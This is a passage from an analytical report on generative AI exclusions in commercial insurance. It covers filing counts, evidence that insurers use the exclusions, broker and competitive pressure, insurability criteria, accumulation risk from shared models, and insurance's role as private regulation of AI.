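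A second count, from August 2026, looks much larger. Trades Coverage, an insurance agency and marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 "state-level records" of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Rosanes, who reported the figures, doesn't say what counts as a record.

A record is probably one insurer's entry for one form or one line of insurance in one state. It can't be a policy, because the search covered wordings that insurers had submitted to regulators, not contracts with customers. If so, an insurer that files CG 40 47 for general liability in 40 states creates 40 records, and more if it also files for other lines. The 2,369 records average about 47 in each of 50 jurisdictions, which would fit a few dozen insurers with one or more entries each. "In force" would then mean that the insurer is allowed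 to add the exclusion to policies in that state, so a single record could correspond to thousands of policies or none.

Within a month, in September, Rosanes published an article under the headline that ISO's exclusion "is already on thousands of CGL policies" (CGL is commercial general liability). The article's figure is the same 2,369 records, not a count of policies. The headline could still be true, since one large insurer alone could attach the form to thousands of policies, but the records don't show that any insurer has.

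The counts can also understate the number of insurers able to use an exclusion. In many states, an insurer can authorise ISO to file forms on its behalf, so it may be able to use an exclusion without filing one itself. Surplus lines insurers mostly don't need to file. Roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, according to the law firm PHL Firm, which PYMNTS cites. An insurer could add an ISO endorsement to many of those policies with little redrafting, though the AI endorsements apply only to liability cover.

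According to Insuraviews, about 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath. If insurers used them, exclusions would matter most in these policies because they could leave a company without enough coverage for its largest claims. Suppose a manufacturer has a $1 million general liability policy with no AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. Its insurers might pay the first $1 million of an AI-related injury claim and nothing above that, so a large claim could bankrupt the manufacturer.

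### Evidence of use

Lawyers and brokers report that some insurers do attach the exclusions. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, said in March in *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) that AI exclusions were "becoming more common" and that some were very broad. In April Jones Day described them as "beginning to hit the market". According to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the broker Gallagher says they have started to appear in general liability policies. In November *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them as "spreading" through general liability and E&O policies.

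None of these sources gives a number. Policyholders tend to consult coverage lawyers when a policy's wording worries them, so exclusions may be more common in the policies lawyers see than in the market as a whole. The Willis finding that professional liability insurers moved away from silence during 2025 is broader evidence, but it includes both insurers that grant AI cover and insurers that remove it.

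Insurance Insider found much less use in June 2026, when its market sources said they did not often see insurers or reinsurers in the US using the exclusions. Several stressed that filing an exclusion does not oblige an insurer to use it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a market split on AI coverage with no clear standard, and its page title was "Most carriers are silent on AI".

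Verisk's Joe Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting the ISO forms when he spoke to Insurance Journal in July 2026. He said insurers were very interested, but that any new endorsement attracts interest. Before the forms were released, Verisk had expected insurers to "quickly roll out" the exclusions, Big “I” reported. The lawyer Alana McMullin thought the rise in filings probably meant insurers would start using the exclusions, and she expected "rapid adoption" of some form of AI exclusion in most lines.

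These accounts can all be true if insurers were using the exclusions selectively in the first half of 2026, adding them for customers or lines that worried them and leaving most policies unchanged. Lawyers would then see plenty of examples even though the exclusions were not common across the market. This is an inference from impressions, since no one appears to have published a count of policies with an AI exclusion.

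### Pressure from brokers and competitors

Insurers are also likely to use the exclusions selectively for commercial reasons. Insurance Insider's sources described a softening market in liability insurance, in which insurers compete harder for business and prices fall. An insurer that adds a broad exclusion in such a market offers less cover just when its customers can most easily go elsewhere.

Brokers can make that threat effective because they choose which insurers to approach for a client. Resistance from brokers reportedly led one insurer to withdraw an AI clause it had already put to the market. Haynes Boone tells policyholders that AI exclusions are negotiable. However, a large company with several insurers bidding for its business will find it easier to negotiate than a small contractor will.

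In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, also warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini reports. Speaking on a call about the company's results, he said there had been very limited claim activity to date and called for a discussion of how AI changes exposures and how the risks accumulate. Marsh represents insurance buyers and earns its income by placing cover for them, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions. But insurers that want Marsh's clients have to take its objection into account even if they disagree.

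Some insurers have begun to offer cover for AI risks that others may exclude. CFC added express AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that on 17 September Beazley confirmed affirmative AI cover in its cyber and technology E&O policies, and CFC announced such cover for financial institutions. These products put the most pressure on insurers that sell cyber and professional cover, and less on general liability insurers, since Trades Coverage found no admitted product that would replace the cover the ISO forms remove.

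### The London market

CFC and Beazley come from the London market, which has so far relied less on exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the insurers at Lloyd's and drafts model clauses for them, had produced no equivalent of the ISO forms by June 2026. Its head of technical underwriting, David Powell, told Insurance Insider that the association was "waiting for an instruction from a market to produce something for them". He saw "a growing appetite" for wording that spells out AI cover.

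London insurers have no model AI clause to copy, but they can still write their own restrictions, as the QBE sublimit and Beazley's draft terms show. Lloyd's has not ordered its insurers to end silent AI, as it did with silent cyber, so a London insurer can leave its policies silent on AI for as long as its customers and reinsurers accept that.

### The renewals at the end of 2026

Most business policies run for a year, and insurers generally add exclusions at renewal, which limits what evidence from early 2026 can show. Trades Coverage found that monthly filings in support of the ISO exclusions peaked at 413 in February, after many policies had already renewed on 1 January. An insurer that received approval in March could attach the form to a policy renewing in July, but would normally have to wait until 2027 to attach it to one renewing in January.

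When sources said in June that they seldom saw the exclusions, many insurers had only just gained the right to use them. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expected the 2026 renewals to give the "first real indication" of how widely insurers would adopt AI exclusions. In December Lyons still wrote that insurers were "starting to explicitly address AI in their policies", and gave no adoption figure. The 1 January 2027 renewals will be the first January renewals for which insurers have had most of a year to obtain approvals and decide which customers should receive the exclusions.

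## What the exclusions show about how insurers judge AI risk

Several of the largest insurers have filed to exclude AI losses from their policies. One simple inference is that they consider AI too dangerous to insure, since that is why insurers exclude a risk. Their judgement deserves attention because they lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them the strongest financial reason to judge AI correctly.

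Insurers' requests to exclude AI are weak evidence that they consider it dangerous, mainly because an exclusion shows only that an insurer doesn't want a risk in that policy at that price. Insurers cover rocket launches, which sometimes end in explosions, because they can charge enough to make it worthwhile. Property policies usually exclude wear and tear, which is rarely dangerous, because it is certain to happen. Filing an exclusion also puts little of an insurer's money at stake. Submitting a form costs little, and ISO, which drafted the standard exclusions, pays no claims.

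An insurer might exclude AI for at least four other reasons. These can overlap, but each predicts different behaviour.

| Why an insurer might exclude AI | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| It judges AI too dangerous | Refuse cover at any price, even for well-tested systems |
| It cannot measure the risk | Cover systems it can test, and widen cover as claims data accumulate |
| It fears accumulation | Cover isolated errors, but cap or exclude failures of widely shared models |
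| It wants to sell AI cover separately | Exclude AI from one policy and sell the same cover in another |
| It wants an option in case claims rise | File exclusions, attach few of them, and attach many more after large claims |

### Measuring the risk

Insurers often assess new risks against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five are actuarial. Losses should occur at random, the insurer should be able to bear the largest possible loss, and the average loss should be moderate. Losses should also be frequent enough to estimate, and the customer should not know much more about the risk than the insurer does (information asymmetry). Two concern the market: premiums must cover the insurer's costs but remain affordable, and customers must find the coverage limits acceptable. The last two require the coverage to be consistent with public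 policy and the law.

In their October 2025 report for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on all nine insurability criteria. They judged that it violates three of them under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. CSIS lists the same three in one passage but replaces average loss amount with loss frequency in another. The association's summary of the report confirms that average loss amount is correct.

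The high ratings that Jia and colleagues give AI for maximum and average loss are limited evidence that it is dangerous. They describe serious harms, such as faulty AI-written code that disrupts services across an economy, but they call their ratings subjective and a basis for discussion. They also say that insurers have too little historical data to estimate the average loss. CSIS shows how widely losses vary, from Air Canada's C$812 to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. That range exaggerates the difficulty of insuring deployers, because Anthropic is a developer and few of its customers could face such a claim.

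Information asymmetry creates two problems. Customers may take less care once they are insured (moral hazard), and those with the riskiest systems may be the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection). The Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries gives some support for adverse selection, because firms that had experienced severe generative AI failures showed more demand for cover. But those firms may simply have learned from experience, and the survey measured demand, not how often AI causes losses. More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, a result that Jia and colleagues themselves found surprisingly high.

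Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, which predicts and classifies, relatively insurable. The difficulty of measuring generative AI's risks could therefore explain ISO's exclusions, but not the full breadth of Berkley's.

Underwriters in London seem less worried than the American filings might suggest. The Lloyd's Market Association's mid-2025 survey covered 65 loss scenarios, and underwriters gave 94% of the responses. Only four scenarios drew enough answers to analyse. The association scored each scenario out of 25 by multiplying ratings for plausibility and size of loss. Bad professional advice produced by AI scored 10.72 and an outage caused by an AI malfunction scored 9.82, both "moderate". A passenger's injury in a self-driving car rated "low" and a product recall "minimal". Only 18% of all responses described customers' management of these risks as inadequate.

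The results rest mostly on opinion and come from very small samples. The association reports that 58% of respondents thought bad professional advice could cause a loss up to the full policy limit, but its percentages are consistent with 19 respondents, so this was probably 11 people. The survey is still useful because it asked underwriters for their views, and they didn't describe a risk too dangerous to insure.

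Testudo, which tracks US litigation over generative AI, counted more than 700 cases between 2020 and 2025, according to Gallagher Re. Cases reportedly grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, including 137% in the last year. The Royal Gazette notes that Testudo also provides AI liability cover through Lloyd's, so it benefits if businesses worry about being sued. CSIS describes the 978% as growth in the cumulative number of lawsuits, which can never fall. If that is right, the count in 2021 was only about 65.

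It is also unclear how many of these cases concern the policies that insurers want to change. Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* lists patent and copyright infringement as the most common claims. Many copyright suits target the developers that trained the models, and general liability policies already exclude patent claims. Other counts differ widely. Gallagher cites over 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning, while CSIS cites a Wolfe Research estimate of about 800 consumer AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025 alone. None of these figures is a loss rate, because none accounts for how much businesses used AI. That use also grew quickly. In McKinsey surveys cited by Jia and colleagues, the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025.

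An insurer that cannot measure a risk can charge more to allow for the uncertainty instead of excluding the risk. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, this is likely to raise costs for everyone. Poor measurement is therefore a better explanation for exclusions in policies where competition keeps insurers from raising prices than in policies where they can charge more.

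### Accumulation: the same expected loss at a different price

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. It should expect 100 losses a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The total would then fall between about $90 million and $110 million in roughly two years out of three, and would almost never exceed $150 million.

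Now suppose all 10,000 customers use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once and otherwise causes no losses. Each customer faces the same risk as before, and the insurer's expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The standard deviation of its annual cost rises to about $1 billion.

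This affects the price because the insurer must be able to pay claims in the bad year. With independent losses, $50 million of capital on top of the expected cost would be ample. With the shared model, the insurer needs nearly $10 billion. If investors want a 5% annual return on that capital, it costs $250 per policy in the independent case and almost $50,000 in the shared one. Each policy must also cover an expected loss of $10,000. Many customers who would pay $10,250 would refuse to pay $60,000, so the cover could disappear even though AI had become no more dangerous to any of them.

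Real portfolios lie somewhere between these extremes. Customers use the same model for different tasks, so a flaw that ruins legal research might not affect a warehouse. Some customers also check the model's output. But a failure that hit only one customer in ten would still cost this insurer $1 billion.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at a single company but cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* after comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that dependence on a few foundation models was the clearest new obstacle to insurability, while many other AI risks were familiar liability or cyber risks in a new form. They used insurers' public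 statements, not the contracts themselves.

Insurers usually limit their losses from any one storm or earthquake by spreading their policies across regions. That would help less with AI, because a model failure could quickly reach many industries and countries, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

Insurers are right to be cautious about accumulation, but the exclusions are poorly designed to address it. ISO's wording removes cover for one restaurant's mistake as well as for a failure that hits thousands of businesses. An insurer worried only about shared failures could cap its total payments for any one provider's model. It would need to know which models its customers use, but insurers seldom ask for this information at present.

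### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers want to cover AI risk, and they have found others willing to back them. Munich Re has sold aiSure cover since 2018. Its experts examine a customer's model, the two sides agree on a standard of accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for losses from causes including errors and hallucinations. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Chaucer, Axis Capital and Swiss Re among Armilla's backers. AIUC offers up to $50 million, and CFC has added AI cover to existing policies. OpenAI reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, though CSIS notes that this is small compared with the claims against the company.

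These products suggest that insurers do not generally consider AI too dangerous to insure. Their low limits may reflect caution about large losses, but the first cyber policies had low limits too. Leung and colleagues conclude that the market is "sorting AI risk by peril", with different insurers accepting different kinds of loss.

The terms of AI insurance products also offer some evidence about why insurers exclude AI risks. Munich Re covers models that it has tested, which is consistent with measurement being the main obstacle. AXA XL has offered a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policies since October 2024, but mainly for companies that develop and deploy their own models. Businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT may get nothing from it. CSIS attributes this restriction to the difficulty of checking a model that the customer doesn't control. Fear of accumulation would produce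 the same restriction, because a company's own model is less likely to fail at thousands of other businesses. Accumulation would be the better explanation if insurers refused to cover a well-audited company that relies on a popular model but covered similar companies with their own models.

AXA is also among the leading filers of AI exclusions. AXA XL's endorsement covers risks such as data poisoning and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but it wouldn't replace the cover for injuries and defamation that ISO's forms remove from general liability policies. AXA's filing of exclusions is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that it wants to sell the cover separately. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer at Covington who has advised insurers on these exclusions, does see insurers repeating the "playbook" of cyber insurance.

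Testudo's product comes closer, since Big “I” lists bodily injury, property damage and defamation among the losses it covers. But Testudo is not one of the insurers named as filing exclusions, and an insurer that removes AI cover earns nothing when its customer buys that cover from another company. The separate-sale explanation will look stronger if the insurers that filed the exclusions start to sell matching cover themselves.

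CSIS lists Chubb among the insurers that have filed AI exclusions, yet Chubb's April 2026 guide, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, calls AI "a multiplier of existing insured perils". The guide matches 20 AI incidents with the existing policies most likely to cover them. For example, it classifies payroll fraud that uses a cloned voice as a crime loss.

Chubb's positions may be consistent. The guide comes from its European company, while the filings are American. The guide also includes a warning that AI could make losses more correlated. An insurer might also exclude a "multiplier" because its old premiums are now too low. But it would be odd for a company that considered AI uninsurable to tell customers which of their policies should pay.

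### Keeping an option open

The option explanation best fits what insurers have done so far. They have filed many exclusions but appear to have used them sparingly. Paige Cheasley of Gallagher expects insurers to wait for AI claims to develop before introducing exclusions, and to be reluctant to go first. In Gallagher's survey of insurance professionals, just over half of those who reported AI losses among their insureds said insurance had covered the losses in full, 44% said it had covered part, and 3% said the losses were uninsured.

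An insurer that already believed AI was too dangerous to cover would have little reason to leave an approved exclusion unused. Keeping the exclusion available suggests that the insurer thinks claims might rise sharply. But this costs so little that it would be worth doing even if the insurer thought the chance was small, so the number of filings is weak evidence of how large that chance is. The idea that insurers are holding exclusions in reserve will become more convincing if they attach them widely soon after a few expensive judgments, and less convincing if they do so before claims increase.

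### Why exclusions say little about catastrophic risk

The exclusions are even weaker evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A liability policy with a $1 million limit pays at most $1 million in damages for an incident, whether the harm comes to $2 million or $2 billion. The insurer may also pay defence costs, but it has little financial reason to distinguish between the two. It cares much more about how many of its policies it would have to pay out on.

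Insurers could exclude AI because they expect many ordinary claims, even if they think a catastrophe is impossible. They could also profit from covering AI that posed a serious risk of catastrophe, because most of the loss would fall on other people. A catastrophe that triggered thousands of policies at once would matter to them, but each policy's limit would still cap what they had to pay under it.

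Trout and colleagues treat catastrophic AI risk separately from ordinary AI cover. They think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For collapses of critical infrastructure, chemical or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems, they propose arrangements such as a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass losses to investors) and government backstops.

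### Insurance as private regulation

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States and are "regulating by withdrawal". Many businesses cannot operate without insurance, so a refusal to insure an activity can work like a ban. In 2012, for example, the US and its allies cut Iranian oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. Insurers can also improve safety by attaching conditions to cover. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. But a business cannot regain cover lost to an AI exclusion by taking more care.

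The best reply is that even if insurers withdrew cover for AI, the effect would not be like a ban. Ports turn away uninsured tankers, but few people ask a restaurant to prove that its policy covers chatbots. Businesses already operate without cover for many risks, including most patent claims. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that they were already insured for generative AI. A firm that doesn't notice an exclusion won't use less AI because of it, and one that does notice has a reason to be careful, because it will pay for its own mistakes. But this reply fails when the firm can't afford to pay, because the people it has harmed then go without compensation. That seems a more serious objection to broad exclusions than slower adoption of AI.

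Insurers might not make AI safer even if they covered it. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers had done little to improve security, CSIS reports. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. They may also have helped finance more attacks by reimbursing ransoms.

CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good ways to inspect their customers' security and never systematically pooled data on incidents. For AI, it proposes licensed independent auditors and a federal incident database. Trout and colleagues cite precedents such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, and the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to find recurring causes of injury. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require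 standard data on AI incidents, so the two sides agree on the need for better data. Even with better data, an insurer that demands expensive safeguards will lose customers to competitors unless the safeguards save more in claims than they cost.

An article on the OECD's website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding*, urges insurers to require good AI risk management for full cover and to reward it with lower premiums. Suitable practices would include bias testing, continuing risk assessments and incident response plans. The article says cyber insurance succeeded in raising security across industries, but it gives no data to support this, and Schwarcz and Wolff concluded otherwise.

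The strongest objection is that insurers don't yet know which of these practices prevent losses. If a discount rewards paperwork that doesn't prevent them, the insurer loses money without making anyone safer. The article notes that some insurers covered mortgage products they could not assess before the 2008 financial crisis and later needed bailouts. That history is a reason to ask customers for more information, as the article recommends, but also to refuse cover until the information is good enough.

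Munich Re avoids part of the problem by testing the model itself. This works well for the AI mortgage-screening tool it insures, because both sides can measure the tool's error rate. Testing an agent that answers email and makes payments is much harder. Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that such agents can behave differently from one run to the next and leave few records of why they acted.
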